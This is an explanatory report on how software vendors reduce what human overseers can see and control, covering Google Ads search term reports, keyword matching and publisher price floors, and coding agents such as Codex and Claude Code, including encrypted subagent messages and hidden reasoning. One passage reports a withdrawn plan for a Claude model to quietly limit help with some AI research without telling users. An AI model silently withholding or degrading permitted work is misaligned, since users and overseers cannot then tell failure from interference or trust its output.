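# When AI vendors reduce the controls and visibility available to human overseers

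## The parts of an oversight interface and how each can shrink

Google charges advertisers when someone clicks their ads, and gives them a report of the searches that led to those clicks. Since September 2020, as Search Engine Roundtable reported at the time, the report has left out searches made by too few people, even if the advertiser paid for the click.

Companies that sell automated products decide what their customers can see, set, approve and stop, and they sometimes withdraw some of this access after customers have come to rely on it. The same roles recur whether the product places ads or writes software. The vendor is the company that builds and sells or operates the product, such as Google. The principal is the person or organisation the product acts for, usually the vendor's customer, such as a flower shop that advertises. The overseer is the person who watches the product for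 the principal and can correct or stop it. This might be the shop's owner or someone at a marketing agency. The oversight interface is everything the overseer uses to see what the product does and to change or stop it.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) make a similar distinction for AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to take actions as well as produce text. One party gives the agent its objective and authority, and a human operator may approve, monitor or take over on that party's behalf. In practice, one person often does both jobs. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means to do it.

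Oversight requires being able to monitor an agent in real time and override it where necessary, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts it. Observability is how much of a product's behaviour an overseer can learn from what the interface shows, and formal models of monitoring define it precisely. An override is a control that lets a person replace, reverse or halt the product's decision. An overseer can have one without the other. For example, a flower shop may be able to block any search it likes without knowing which searches are wasting its money.

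### Five parts, in one company

Suppose a payroll company uses a coding agent to maintain its software. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a program in which a language model reads code, edits files and runs commands. The company is the principal, and its developers and security staff are the overseers. Their interface has five parts: reports, settings, visible reasoning, action logs, and approvals and overrides.

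Reports add up what the agent did over many tasks. The payroll company can use them to learn what the agent costs and which projects it keeps failing on. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such figures to track which tools the agent calls and how often its sandbox, the closed environment that limits what it can touch, blocks an action. Another example is Google's search query report, now called the search terms report, which lists the searches that brought clicks on an advertiser's ads, with their cost and results. Google's *About the search terms report* gives the example of a tulip seller who chose the keyword "flowers", saw in the report that the ad also appeared for "red roses" and "purple orchids", and narrowed the keyword.

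Settings take effect before the agent starts work. The payroll company can forbid the agent to open the file that holds the company's database passwords and require it to ask before publishing code. Anthropic gives similar rules as examples in its Claude Code documentation, and lets an administrator impose them on every machine so that individual developers cannot loosen them. In advertising, the corresponding settings control keyword matching, the rules that decide which searches match an advertiser's chosen keyword.

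Visible reasoning is the text a model writes while working toward an answer or an action. The full text is the reasoning trace, and a reasoning summary is a shorter version, written by a model, that the vendor shows instead. If a payroll developer asks an agent to change one state's overtime rules and the trace discusses changing every state's, the developer can stop the agent before it edits anything. But visible reasoning helps only as far as it is faithful to the process that produced the action, as Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, a study of 22 agent systems. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that most never looked at the agent's reasoning of their own accord while it worked.

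An action log is a stored record of an agent's instructions, tool calls, file accesses and results. With the log, the payroll company can reconstruct which of the agent's 400 tasks last month deleted a table of tax codes, whereas a report would give only the total. OpenAI's security staff use Codex logs to investigate events. Ordinary security software shows them that a process started or a file changed, and they check the agent's log for the original request, the approvals and the tool results, which help explain why. Logs matter more when the agent hands part of a task to another AI agent, called a subagent, because the instruction the subagent receives may be the only evidence of where a misunderstanding began.

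Approvals and overrides let a person intervene. An approval prompt asks a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. Codex issues one when, for example, it needs to do something outside its sandbox, though customers can switch on a mode in which a subagent approves some of these requests instead. Overrides include stopping a run, taking over the work and undoing it. Claude Code saves a copy of files before each edit so that a developer can restore them. No override can recall a payroll file that the agent has already sent to the wrong bank, and *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail for such irreversible actions. Prompts also depend on the attention of whoever answers them. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because of the rush to deliver.

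### How a part can shrink

The simplest way to shrink an oversight interface is to remove parts of it. In August 2024, the court in the US government's search case against Google found that Google's text ads had become worse for advertisers in two ways. Advertisers received less information in search query reports, and they "no longer can opt out of keyword matching", according to the court's passage as quoted in an exhibit in the Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*.

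A vendor can also leave a feature in place but switch it off by default. Unlike with removal, users can still turn it back on. Claude Code now has reasoning summaries off by default in interactive sessions, according to Anthropic's release notes, which name the setting that restores them. A developer at the payroll company who knows about the setting can change one line to see the summaries from then on, and the company can add that line to its standard configuration.

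The default still matters because many people never change it. Dhanorkar and colleagues deliberately sought out experienced, heavy users, yet some of them relied on whatever controls came with the agent. One said they had "not messed around with the configurations too much". The Department of Justice and its co-plaintiffs argued in the Google case that defaults have a powerful effect on how people search. That was one side's argument about search engines, and 17 interviews cannot show how many users of coding agents keep the defaults, but both suggest that defaults influence what people use. Hiding the summaries also keeps the reasoning text out of the transcripts stored on the user's machine, according to dsebastien's *Claude Code Configuration*. A developer who turns the summaries on after an accident will therefore have them for the next session but not for the one in which the accident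 happened.

An interface can also shrink by showing less detail, which is harder to notice. Google offers advertisers a second view, search terms insights, which includes rare searches but groups them into themes or into a line called "other queries". The flower shop can see how a group performed, but not the wording of the individual searches, which it needs in order to block them.

Encryption keeps the record complete but makes it unreadable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that, from early June 2026, the session history in Codex showed an unreadable string where developers could previously read the task the main agent gave a subagent. The payroll company can still tell that one agent instructed another, but not what the instruction was. OpenAI had not given its reasons. Some developers suspected that it wanted to prevent distillation,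 which means training one model on another's outputs to give it similar abilities. The Decoder thought privacy was an equally plausible explanation.

Vendors can also delete records sooner. Starting 1 June 2026, Google cut the retention period for hourly, daily and weekly advertising data to 37 months, while monthly, quarterly and annual data remain available for 11 years. The 11-year policy had taken effect only in November 2024 and had covered the hourly, daily and weekly data as well (PPC Land, 2026). An advertiser can still compare this December with the December of five years ago, but can no longer see weekly figures for the earlier one.

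The easiest change to miss is one that keeps an option's name but alters what it does. Claude Code has a "verbose" mode, a word that programmers take to mean full output. When users complained that they could no longer see which files the agent was reading, Boris Cherny of Anthropic replied, in a statement quoted on Hacker News, that the company had "repurposed" this mode to show file paths, without the full reasoning. Someone who checked only that verbose mode existed and was switched on would have missed the change. Google's "exact match" option for advertisers has a similarly misleading name, since it also matches close variants of the keyword, including different words with the same meaning.

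### Two layers of delegation

The payroll company delegates twice. It relies on OpenAI or Anthropic to build the agent, run the model and supply the interface, and then both the company and the vendor rely on the system to do what they asked. The model may misread a task even when the vendor has done everything it promised, or the vendor may change the product while the model still works as designed. To check for either problem, the company has to use what the vendor supplies.

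OpenAI's documentation for its multi-agent mode, in which a main agent creates and directs subagents, describes three layers of instructions. The customer writes the first. OpenAI adds its own, which it publishes but the customer cannot edit or remove. The main agent then writes more instructions for its subagents. By default three subagents can work at once, but there is no fixed limit on how many the system creates during a run or how many levels of delegation it uses. The customer receives the messages between agents in encrypted form, and reasoning summaries are unavailable in this mode. A payroll developer therefore knows the first two sets of instructions but has to infer the third from what the subagents did. Mitchell and colleagues consider a human in the loop a meaningful safeguard only if that person "can independently see into the loop".

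What the vendor can see and what the customer can see can change in opposite directions. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's servers decrypt Codex's encrypted messages but the developer's machine does not, so only the vendor's side has the readable text, whether or not anyone at OpenAI reads it. A vendor may meanwhile learn more about its customers. After Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of code, developers found a part of Claude Code that appears to scan users' prompts for signs of frustration, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*.

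The gap can include the vendor's own interference with the product. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 would limit its help with some AI research without telling the user when it did so. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers and developers objected, and the company retreated, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Under the original plan, a customer who got a poor answer could not have told whether the model had failed or the vendor had limited it. Close monitoring by a vendor may well make a product safer, but the payroll company has to answer to its own clients, and it cannot do so from records that only the vendor can read.

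### When a change is a real reduction

A change to the interface weakens oversight when the overseer can no longer answer a question or make a choice that was possible before, and no equivalent replaces it. Some features can be removed without this effect.

The test counts questions and choices, not the amount of information on the screen. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which presents a visual interface for overseeing coding agents, argues that oversight depends less on how much information is exposed than on whether the relevant information is available at the right time. If a vendor replaces a thousand lines of raw output with a clear list of changed files, and keeps the raw output one click away, the payroll company has lost nothing and has probably gained. The test also concerns what overseers are able to do, even if they rarely do it, since developers who never read a log in an ordinary week will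 want it after an accident.

Most disputes will be over the word "equivalent". Google's line for "other queries" is not an equivalent for the missing searches, because an advertiser can't use it to identify and block a bad one. A readable copy on the user's own machine, which developers asked OpenAI to keep, would be an equivalent for the encrypted messages in Codex. The shorter retention period is harder to judge. Google recommended that customers export their older data before the deadline. Advertisers who did so can still answer every question they could before, though they have to store the data themselves, while those who missed the notice can no longer answer questions that depend on the older data. Whether an export counts as an equivalent therefore depends partly on how much warning customers get and how much work it takes, and reasonable people will disagree about where to draw the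 line.

A real reduction may still be justified, for instance to protect the privacy of the people who made the searches. A product that never had an action log passes the test because nothing has been taken away, although its overseers can see no more than those who lost one. A minimum interface requirement, a rule that a product must offer at least certain controls, records and overrides, would cover both situations. Feng and colleagues favour regulating even features that vendors already have good commercial reasons to offer, since a developer might later drop them for convenience, under market pressure or after an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of users.

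## Reports that omit part of what the system did

Google decides which searches an ad appears on, within limits the advertiser sets, and its search query report lets the advertiser check those decisions. The report is unusually well documented because the US antitrust case against Google put internal emails about it on the public record.

### How an advertiser uses the report

Suppose the flower shop has chosen the keyword "roses" and someone types "red roses" into Google. Google matches the search to the keyword and enters the shop's ad in an auction against other advertisers. The ad appears, the person clicks, and the shop pays. A row for "red roses" then appears in the report. According to Google's guide to the report, one column shows how closely the search matched the keyword. Another shows which keyword triggered the ad, but advertisers have to turn it on.

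If "red roses" sells well, the shop can make it a keyword and bid more for it. If a row shows that people wanted something else, the shop can add a negative keyword, which keeps its ad off searches containing that word. In Google's example, a seller of spectacles finds its ad appearing for "wine glasses" and excludes "wine". That also stops the ad appearing for "wine glass rack" and other searches the seller has never seen. One row can therefore prevent many bad clicks, so a missing row can cost the shop more than the click it would have recorded.

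### The threshold of 2020

Google began offering the search terms report in 2007. Until 2020, a search was listed if it led to a single click, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the ruling that held Google to be a monopolist. From autumn 2020, a search needed 50 "cookied impressions" a day. An impression is one appearance on a screen, and "cookied" presumably means that the browser carried a cookie, the small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser. Google looks at volume across all its searches, not just at one advertiser's ads, according to Naresh (2021) in *Improving the search terms report while maintaining user privacy*, a post for Google's advertisers. A search is therefore left out if its wording is rare, regardless of the advertiser's size.

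Google expected "substantial" data loss and knew that Expedia and Booking.com had said the change would harm them. JPMorgan Chase estimated that about 5% of keywords were missing from its reports before the change and 20% afterwards. Search Engine Land's *Google's search terms move will make millions in ad spend invisible* reported that one marketing agency found more than 20% of search terms had become invisible. Another agency, Seer Interactive, put the figure at 28% of paid search budgets in *Google Ads removes search terms for 28 percent of paid search budgets* (2020). These numbers are not strictly comparable, because the bank counted keywords, the first agency counted search terms and Seer measured spending. The estimates all put the gap at a fifth or more, though they come from customers and their agents, who had reason to complain.

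The advertiser still paid for the missing clicks and saw them in its totals. If the flower shop bought 200 clicks in a month and the rows account for 160, it can work out that 40 are missing and what they cost, but not what the people who clicked were looking for. Kinshuk Jerath, the government's expert witness, compared this to a supermarket that takes your money without telling you what you bought.

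Google did not disclose the threshold either. Its notice to advertisers, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google Ads to limit Search Terms reporting, citing privacy*, said only that the report would cover terms searched by "a significant number of users". An internal question-and-answer sheet for press inquiries advised staff not to reveal the figure, "in keeping with our privacy and security policies". Google could have published the figure, 50, without identifying anyone. Advertisers could then have estimated which searches were likely to be missing, and outside experts could have judged whether the threshold was reasonable.

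The court found that the change made it harder for advertisers to identify negative keywords. Those keywords had become more important because Google had already removed the choice to opt out of looser keyword matching. The Search Engine Land writer who covered the agency's estimate had excluded a word that morning, after a single click on it cost a campaign more than $3. Under the new rule, such a word might never appear in the report, even if it occurred in dozens of different rare searches.

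A year later Google expanded the report to include searches where an ad appeared but nobody clicked, with data going back to February 2021. Google estimated that advertisers would see 6.5 times more search term data on average, according to Search Engine Journal. Naresh confirmed in Search Engine Land's *Google search terms report adds historical query data for impressions without clicks* (2021) that the threshold stayed the same. The added data helped advertisers see where their ads were failing to attract clicks, but it did not reveal the searches behind the paid clicks that the report already omitted.

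Advertisers could still see rare searches from before September 2020, when the one-click rule applied. In the same announcement, Google said it would remove those below the new threshold on 1 February 2022, giving customers nearly five months to export them. Later in 2022, Google brought a similar threshold to Google Analytics, its separate product for measuring website visits (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Analytics Makes Privacy Changes To Google Ads Search Queries Report*, 2022).

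### Did privacy require it?

Google argued in its defence that detailed search data can reveal who its users are. In its post-trial filing, Google (2024) added that the whole industry was tightening its privacy practices and that Microsoft limited its own reports similarly. It found "more than a little irony" in antitrust plaintiffs attacking it for protecting users too well. The comparison with Microsoft is probably its best point, because a much smaller rival trying to win advertisers has good reason to show them more. If Microsoft also holds data back, market power can't be the whole explanation.

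The court nonetheless called the privacy rationale "suspect", citing Google's own records. In one email Adam Juda, a Google executive, questioned whether trimming the report "could or should be turned into" a privacy measure "without a lot of thought". This suggests that Google planned to trim the report before it came up with the privacy rationale, though one sentence from an email can't settle that. Another record contains the argument that searches are not personally identifying information, since anyone can type anyone else's Social Security number into a search box. That is a fair point about whether a search identifies the person who made it, but a weaker answer to the concern that someone's number could end up in an advertiser's report.

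The internal evidence is mixed. According to another document, Google had decided to treat searches as personal data for this purpose, even though it had "reasonable arguments" that many of them were not. A company may in good faith choose the cautious reading of an uncertain rule. The court's finding does not rule out that privacy played some part.

One-click rows can reveal private information even if Google doesn't name anyone. Suppose someone searches for "apology flowers after affair", clicks the shop's ad and places an order. If the report lists one click for that search on a day when only one customer came through an ad, the shop can match the search to the name on the order and learn something the customer never told it.

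Google's threshold is poorly designed for this problem. It counts searches across all of Google, so a common search such as "apology flowers" would still be listed even if it brought the shop only one click. The shop could match that row to a customer just as easily. To prevent this, Google would need to require a minimum number of clicks per advertiser. The current rule instead keeps unusual wording from being disclosed, so the best argument for it is that rare searches are more likely to contain names, addresses and account numbers.

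A filter can look for those directly. *Anonymizing search click-and-query data while maintaining utility* (Jerome, 2026), a set of slides from the rival search engine DuckDuckGo, proposes one in a related dispute over the search data that Google must share with competitors in Europe. The filter removes searches containing details such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. It then drops any search with a word that occurs fewer than, say, ten times in a reference collection, which catches passwords and unfamiliar names. It also makes location data less precise. DuckDuckGo calculates that this would remove less than 5% of distinct searches, while Google's thresholds for the European data remove more than 99% of them, which account for 42% of search volume.

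DuckDuckGo wants this data and tested the method on its own searches, so these figures deserve some caution. The filter could also let through a search that combines a common first name, a common surname, a town and an illness, because none of the words is rare. Counting how many people made the search is more likely to catch it.

But even if a count is the right tool, it's hard to see why the threshold for advertisers had to be as high as 50 impressions a day. For its European programme, Google requires a search to come from at least 30 signed-in users worldwide over 13 months, and also requires five users for each combination of result, device and country in a quarter. A search made by ten new signed-in users each day would reach 30 users in three days, but would normally never reach 50 impressions a day. Google could have reasons for treating advertisers more strictly, since the European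 data go to different recipients, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

Aggregation, such as the themes in search terms insights, could have addressed much of the privacy concern. However, in September 2021, a year after the rows disappeared, Naresh was still promising those insights for the "coming months".

A total for each word would have been more useful than themes for blocking bad searches. Google could have listed the common words in hidden searches, with the total clicks and cost for each. The flower shop might then have learned that "artificial" had cost it $45 across 30 different searches, and excluded the word without reading any of them. This would not help with rare technical terms, and Google would have to leave out words that could identify someone, but it would have given the Search Engine Land writer the information they needed. Privacy can justify hiding the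 full text of some searches, but it does not explain why advertisers got no substitute when the rows disappeared.

### The changes of 2026

Advertisers have since lost access to some of the report's history and to the exact wording of some searches. According to Google's retention policy, the 37-month limit on detailed figures, in force since 1 June 2026, covers both the Google Ads website and its programming interfaces. Figures on how many different people saw an ad, and how often, remain available for three years. Developers received notice on 1 May, a month before the change, according to PPC Land.

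For everyday work, 37 months is probably enough. A florist planning for Valentine's Day 2027 can still study the same week in each of the three previous years. Losing daily figures matters more to someone investigating an old problem. An advertiser who suspects that a change Google made in mid-June 2022 raised its costs now has only a total for the whole month, so it can't compare the days before and after the change. Privacy is a less obvious reason for the limit here, because the number of clicks on a given day reveals little about who clicked.

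The search terms in the report have also become less reliable. Google's help page on how it chooses between an advertiser's groups of ads now states that some reported search terms are "the best approximation of the user's intent". Its examples are Lens, which searches from a photograph; AI Mode, a conversational form of search; AI Overviews, the generated summaries on results pages; and searches completed from Google's suggestions. The trade press noticed the passage in May 2026, and archived copies show that earlier versions lacked it, according to PPC Land's *Google's search terms report now shows AI intent, not what users typed*. Google has not disclosed when it added the passage.

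Some approximation is unavoidable when a person searches with a photograph, since they typed nothing. AI Mode queries do contain words to report, but PPC Land says they are two to three times the usual length, and the longer a query is, the fewer people will type exactly the same one. The existing threshold would probably exclude most of these queries from the report, so advertisers may learn more from an approximation than from strict use of the threshold.

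An advertiser may mistake the approximation for what a customer typed. Google's guide to the report still describes it as a list of terms that "a significant number of people have used". Stan Oppenheimer, a search advertising consultant quoted by PPC Land, wants Google to label the substitute terms so that advertisers can recognize them. Without a label, the flower shop may exclude a phrase that no customer typed. One practitioner called this work "whack-a-mole with shadows" because similar searches can then return under another reported phrase.

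Some advertisers will suffer more than others. Chris Chambers, the practitioner who made that comparison, pointed out that large online shops record thousands of sales a month, and Google's automated bidding can learn from those which searches are worth paying for. A company that sells industrial equipment and receives a few inquiries a week gives the system much less data, so it depends more on a person reading the report and noticing the word that distinguishes a buyer from a student.

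It is not clear how much of the report these problems now affect. PPC Land mentions estimates that between 27% and 73% of search term data was hidden in 2025, but traces them only to discussions on LinkedIn. The range is too wide and its origin too vague to show whether the gap has grown since 2020. The estimates also do not cover approximated terms, which would not count as hidden because they appear in the report.

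### Reporting for automated campaigns

Google has also made some of its products easier to inspect. In Performance Max, an automated type of ad campaign, the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, text and images, and Google decides where the ads run across its services, including Search and YouTube. In May 2025 Google began rolling out channel reporting, which breaks results down by service, so an advertiser can see, for instance, whether most of its money went to search ads or to video.

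Google later made search terms available too. Its guide now covers Performance Max in the ordinary search terms report, and in November 2025 the company added search term reports for these campaigns to Google Ads Editor, its program for managing many ads at once. In March 2025 Google also raised the limit on negative keywords, which block ads on chosen searches, from 100 to 10,000 per Performance Max campaign, according to PPC Land's timeline. This is a substantial improvement for a business with a large catalogue, because a list of bad searches is of little use if the business can exclude only a hundred of them.

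These changes show that Google has also given advertisers more information, but they do not restore what advertisers lost in 2020. According to the guide, the same rule about rare searches applies to the whole report. An advertiser who moved from an ordinary campaign to Performance Max in 2025 could see much more than one who moved a few years earlier, but still less than any search advertiser could see in 2019.

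Google offers a similar set of reports for AI Max, a newer option that uses AI to match ads to searches beyond the advertiser's own keywords. *About reporting in AI Max for Search campaigns* lists reports on search terms, keywords, landing pages and the text and images in ads. But according to PPC Land, in December 2025 Brad Geddes, co-founder of the advertising software company Adalysis, documented cases in which reports credited AI Max with sales and other results that the advertiser's existing keywords had already been delivering. An advertiser who trusted those figures would overestimate how well AI Max was working and might well increase its budget.

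## Settings that customers can no longer change

Knowing that an ad appeared on the wrong searches is useful to an advertiser only if they can keep it off those searches. In September 2014, Google removed the option that let advertisers stop it from matching their keywords to variations. Vendors have since taken other settings away from website publishers, programmers who build on Anthropic's models, and ChatGPT users.

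Some of these settings limited what a product could do with the customer's money or data, so losing them weakened oversight. Others only adjusted the product's performance or running cost. The test is whether the customer can still prevent the consequences if the vendor's automatic choice is wrong.

### Keyword matching

Advertisers choose a match type for each keyword, which determines how closely a search must resemble it. The strictest types, exact match followed by phrase match, originally required the advertiser's own wording. In 2012 Google loosened both to include "close variants" such as plurals and misspellings, but let advertisers opt out. In an email that March, Nick Fox of Google said he expected advertisers who wanted control to opt out and to "appreciate the option", according to HackerNoon's *Google Has Monopoly Power In The U.S. Text Ads Market*, a copy of part of the government's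 post-trial filing.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that advertisers accounting for about 25% of ad revenue opted out, including Amazon and many of Google's other largest customers. The government's filing describes the figure as a share of exact and phrase match revenue, and says it eventually reached 30%. Google removed the opt-out in 2014, although an internal document acknowledged that this would take control away from advertisers. Google then widened the match types three more times without offering a general opt-out from any of the changes. The table adds illustrative searches for the keyword "kids clothing" to Google's own timeline, which the court's opinion reproduces.

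| Year | Match types affected | What began to count as a match | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Exact and phrase | Plurals, misspellings, abbreviations | "kids clothng" |
| 2017 | Exact | Reordered words, added or missing function words | "clothing for kids" |
| 2018 | Exact | Synonyms and implied words with the same meaning | "children's apparel" |
| 2019 | Phrase and modified broad match | Synonyms and implied words within a longer search | "cheap children's apparel online" |

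In a post to advertisers, Google (2014) defended removing the opt-out. It said that at least 7% of searches contain a misspelling, and that close variants had brought advertisers an average of 7% more exact and phrase match clicks. It also said that people clicked on the ads and went on to buy at about the same rates as before, and that most advertisers would notice no difference because close variants were already the default.

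That last point is compatible with the court's figure, since a few very large advertisers can account for a quarter of revenue. But switching off a default is a deliberate decision, and advertisers who keep it may never have noticed it. The 7% average also combines advertisers who gained a lot with others who may have gained nothing and so had the most reason to opt out.

### Why negative keywords are a poor substitute

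Google advised advertisers to block unwanted variants with negative keywords instead. A Google chart in the court's opinion shows how many variants there can be to block. It lists new matches for the words "kids" and "clothing" after Google's system began to treat "children" as equivalent to "kids", "apparel" and "outfit" as equivalent to "clothing", and "kidswear" as equivalent to the whole phrase. The new matches include "kids outfits", "newborn children's clothing", "kidswear outlet" and "tj maxx kidswear".

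A shop that sells new clothes for schoolchildren gains when its ad is matched to "kids outfits", because someone who searches for that may well buy something. It probably doesn't want to pay to reach the parent of a newborn, or someone looking for T.J. Maxx, a discount chain. The shop can add "newborn" as a negative keyword, but that won't block "newborns", "baby" or "infant". Google's *About negative keywords* explains that negative keywords, unlike ordinary ones, do not expand to variants, so an ad that excludes "running shoes" is still eligible to appear for "running shoe".

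Since 2024, Google has applied each negative keyword to its misspellings too, so advertisers no longer have to enter them separately. For example, Google says one entry can now exclude 1.5 million variations of "YouTube". Plurals and synonyms still need their own entries.

If the shop wanted its ad to appear only for the two words it chose, it would have to exclude "children", "children's", "kidswear", "apparel", "outfit" and "outfits", and then keep adding words as Google's system found more equivalents. These exclusions would also block some good searches, such as "kids clothing and outfits", which contains both of the shop's words. A general opt-out would take one decision and also cover synonyms that nobody at the shop had thought of.

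The shop usually discovers a bad match only after paying for a click. The search query report now omits rare searches, so the shop may never see a query like "nikolai kidswear", which also appears in Google's chart, or learn which word to exclude.

This hurts small advertisers most. Jerath, the government's expert, testified that large advertisers may have automated tools for generating negative keywords, while small ones will not. Even Google's expert agreed that the method "requires work". An internal Google document in the government's filing described "the tedium of continuously adding more and more negatives".

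This setting supported oversight under the test above because it limited which auctions Google could enter with the advertiser's money. Negative keywords restore that limit only for searches the advertiser can foresee or find. The court also found that wider matching puts more bidders into each auction, which tends to raise prices, but its later ruling on remedies did not make Google restore a strict exact match.

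### Minimum prices for website publishers

Google has also taken a choice away from websites that show ads. When a reader opens a page on a newspaper's site, a program called an ad server selects the ad for each space. Many of the ads come through ad exchanges, where advertisers bid against each other. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets. Google held 91% of the market for publishers' ad servers, according to PPC Land (2026).

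A publisher can set a floor, the minimum price at which it will sell an ad space. Publishers used to be able to set a higher floor for Google's exchange than for its rivals, but Google ended this in 2019 with its "unified pricing rules". Publishers could still vary the floor by advertiser or ad size, but each floor had to apply equally to every exchange.

A publisher might want different floors for different exchanges. The auction is first-price, meaning the winner pays what it bid, so buyers try to bid less than the space is worth to them. Suppose the newspaper asks for at least $3 per thousand views from Google's exchange and $2 from a smaller one. A buyer on Google's exchange who values the space at $3.50 must bid at least $3 to have a chance. With a single floor of $2, that buyer might bid $2.60 and still win. With a single floor of $3, the newspaper turns away a buyer on the smaller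 exchange who would have paid $2.40.

Separate floors can also cost a publisher money. If the buyer on Google's exchange will pay at most $2.60, the $3 floor excludes that bid and the newspaper sells the ad space for $2.40 instead. Some publishers may accept such losses to keep a rival exchange in business and avoid depending on Google. Others may have set their floors badly. Google presented the unified rules as a simplification.

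The Virginia court found that the change was part of Google's anticompetitive conduct. In the court's view, the loss of separate floors harmed publishers using Google's ad server, who had few alternatives, and benefited Google's own exchange. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, lists the rules with "First Look" and "Last Look", two earlier practices that gave AdX an advantage over other exchanges in the order of bidding. She says these policies let Google overcharge publishers and control how they priced their ad space.

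Publishers got better reporting in return. Jason Bigler, then a director of product management at Google, said the company would be able to give them reports on all the bids submitted for their ads. A publisher could then see that Google's buyers were paying too little, but could no longer respond by raising the price floor for Google's exchange alone.

This setting also served oversight, for a clearer reason than keyword matching did. The publisher relies on the ad server to sell its space for a good price, but the ad server's owner also runs one of the exchanges where buyers want to pay as little as possible. A separate price floor let the publisher guard against that conflict of interest. Google later offered to end the unified rules for display ads on the open web, and PPC Land reported in September 2026 that the court's remedies would do so.

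### Sampling and thinking settings in AI models

Programmers who use a language model through a vendor's programming interface can include settings in each request. In its newer models, Anthropic has withdrawn four settings that controlled how the model chose its words and how long it reasoned.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ. The token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*), where *T* is the temperature. The higher the temperature, the more often the model picks unlikely tokens.

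If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. This is because it squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token almost every time.

The other two sampling settings remove unlikely tokens. Top_k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, so a top_k of 2 would drop the third token in the example. Top_p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. With a top_p of 0.8, the model would again choose between the first two tokens, because the first alone falls short of 80% and the two together reach 90%.

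A fixed thinking budget sets how many tokens a model may use for reasoning before it answers. A programmer might allow 2,000 tokens for sorting emails and 20,000 for finding a bug.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top_p or top_k to anything other than its default. It also does not accept a fixed thinking budget. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) describes the replacement, adaptive thinking, in which the model can reason more or less at each step or skip reasoning. Customers can set the effort level to low, medium, high, xhigh or max, and can use the prompt to ask for more or less thinking.

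Later models are stricter. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that customers could turn thinking off on the previous model, Claude Opus 5, at high effort or below. On Opus 5.5 they can't turn it off, and requests fail if they try to do so or set a thinking budget. The effort level is now the main control over thinking depth, speed and cost.

Losing the sampling settings mostly affects tuning. A company that wants more varied slogans, or more uniform product descriptions, now has to ask for them in the prompt and check whether the wording works. A low temperature also helped somewhat with testing by making repeated runs more alike and changes in behaviour easier to spot, although even a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical output.

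Low-temperature tests can also mislead an overseer, because they may miss a rare failure that appears in normal use. Running the same test many times under normal conditions is usually better, although it costs more. If the payroll company's agent mishandles a task 2% of the time, 50 independent runs have about a 64% chance of revealing the problem, and about 150 runs would raise the chance to 95%. The company can still run these repeated tests without a temperature setting.

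The thinking budget matters more, because it helped customers control their spending. Opus 5.5 charges $20 per million tokens of output, including thinking, so a budget of 10,000 tokens would limit the cost of thinking to 20 cents a request. Customers can't calculate such a limit from an effort level. They can still limit the total length of a response, but that limit covers both thinking and the answer, so a model that thinks for too long may reach it before finishing the answer.

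Effort levels also change in meaning from one model to the next, whereas a budget of 10,000 tokens is the same number on any model that accepts one. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort level, especially at the top two levels. Defaults change too. When Opus 4.7 came out, Anthropic switched Claude Code users who had never chosen a level to xhigh. For requests that don't specify a level, the default is medium on Opus 5.5, down from high on Opus 5. A company that wants predictable costs therefore has to choose a level explicitly and measure its spending again after each upgrade.

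In Opus 5.5, Anthropic also removed a setting more closely related to oversight. On earlier models, a programmer could force the model to call a tool, meaning a function in the customer's own software. The payroll company might have required the agent to call a tool that looks up the current tax table before it answered a question about overtime. Opus 5.5 rejects such requests, as Claude Fable 5.1 does. Anthropic advises customers to explain in the prompt when the tool applies. It also offers a "strict" mode, which ensures that the data the model sends to a tool has the right format, but not that the model calls the tool.

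The payroll company can no longer force the model to look up the tax table. It can only instruct the model to do so, and the model may not follow the instruction. The company can still forbid all tool use, and it can write its own software to look up the table and reject any answer that disagrees with it. That would be at least as safe as the old setting, since a model that was forced to look up the table could still ignore the result. But the company has to realise that it needs this check and then build it.

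### Model choice in ChatGPT

Until August 2025, paying users of ChatGPT picked a model from a menu that included GPT-4o, a fast general model, and o3, a slower one that reasoned before it answered. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed the older models from the menu, and users could not switch back to them. By default, a router now chose whether a fast or a reasoning version of GPT-5 answered each message, though paying users could still select the reasoning version themselves.

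Many users objected, some because they preferred GPT-4o's manner and others because they had built their work around a particular model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. It then let users bypass the router by choosing between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and gave paying users an option to show some other older models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

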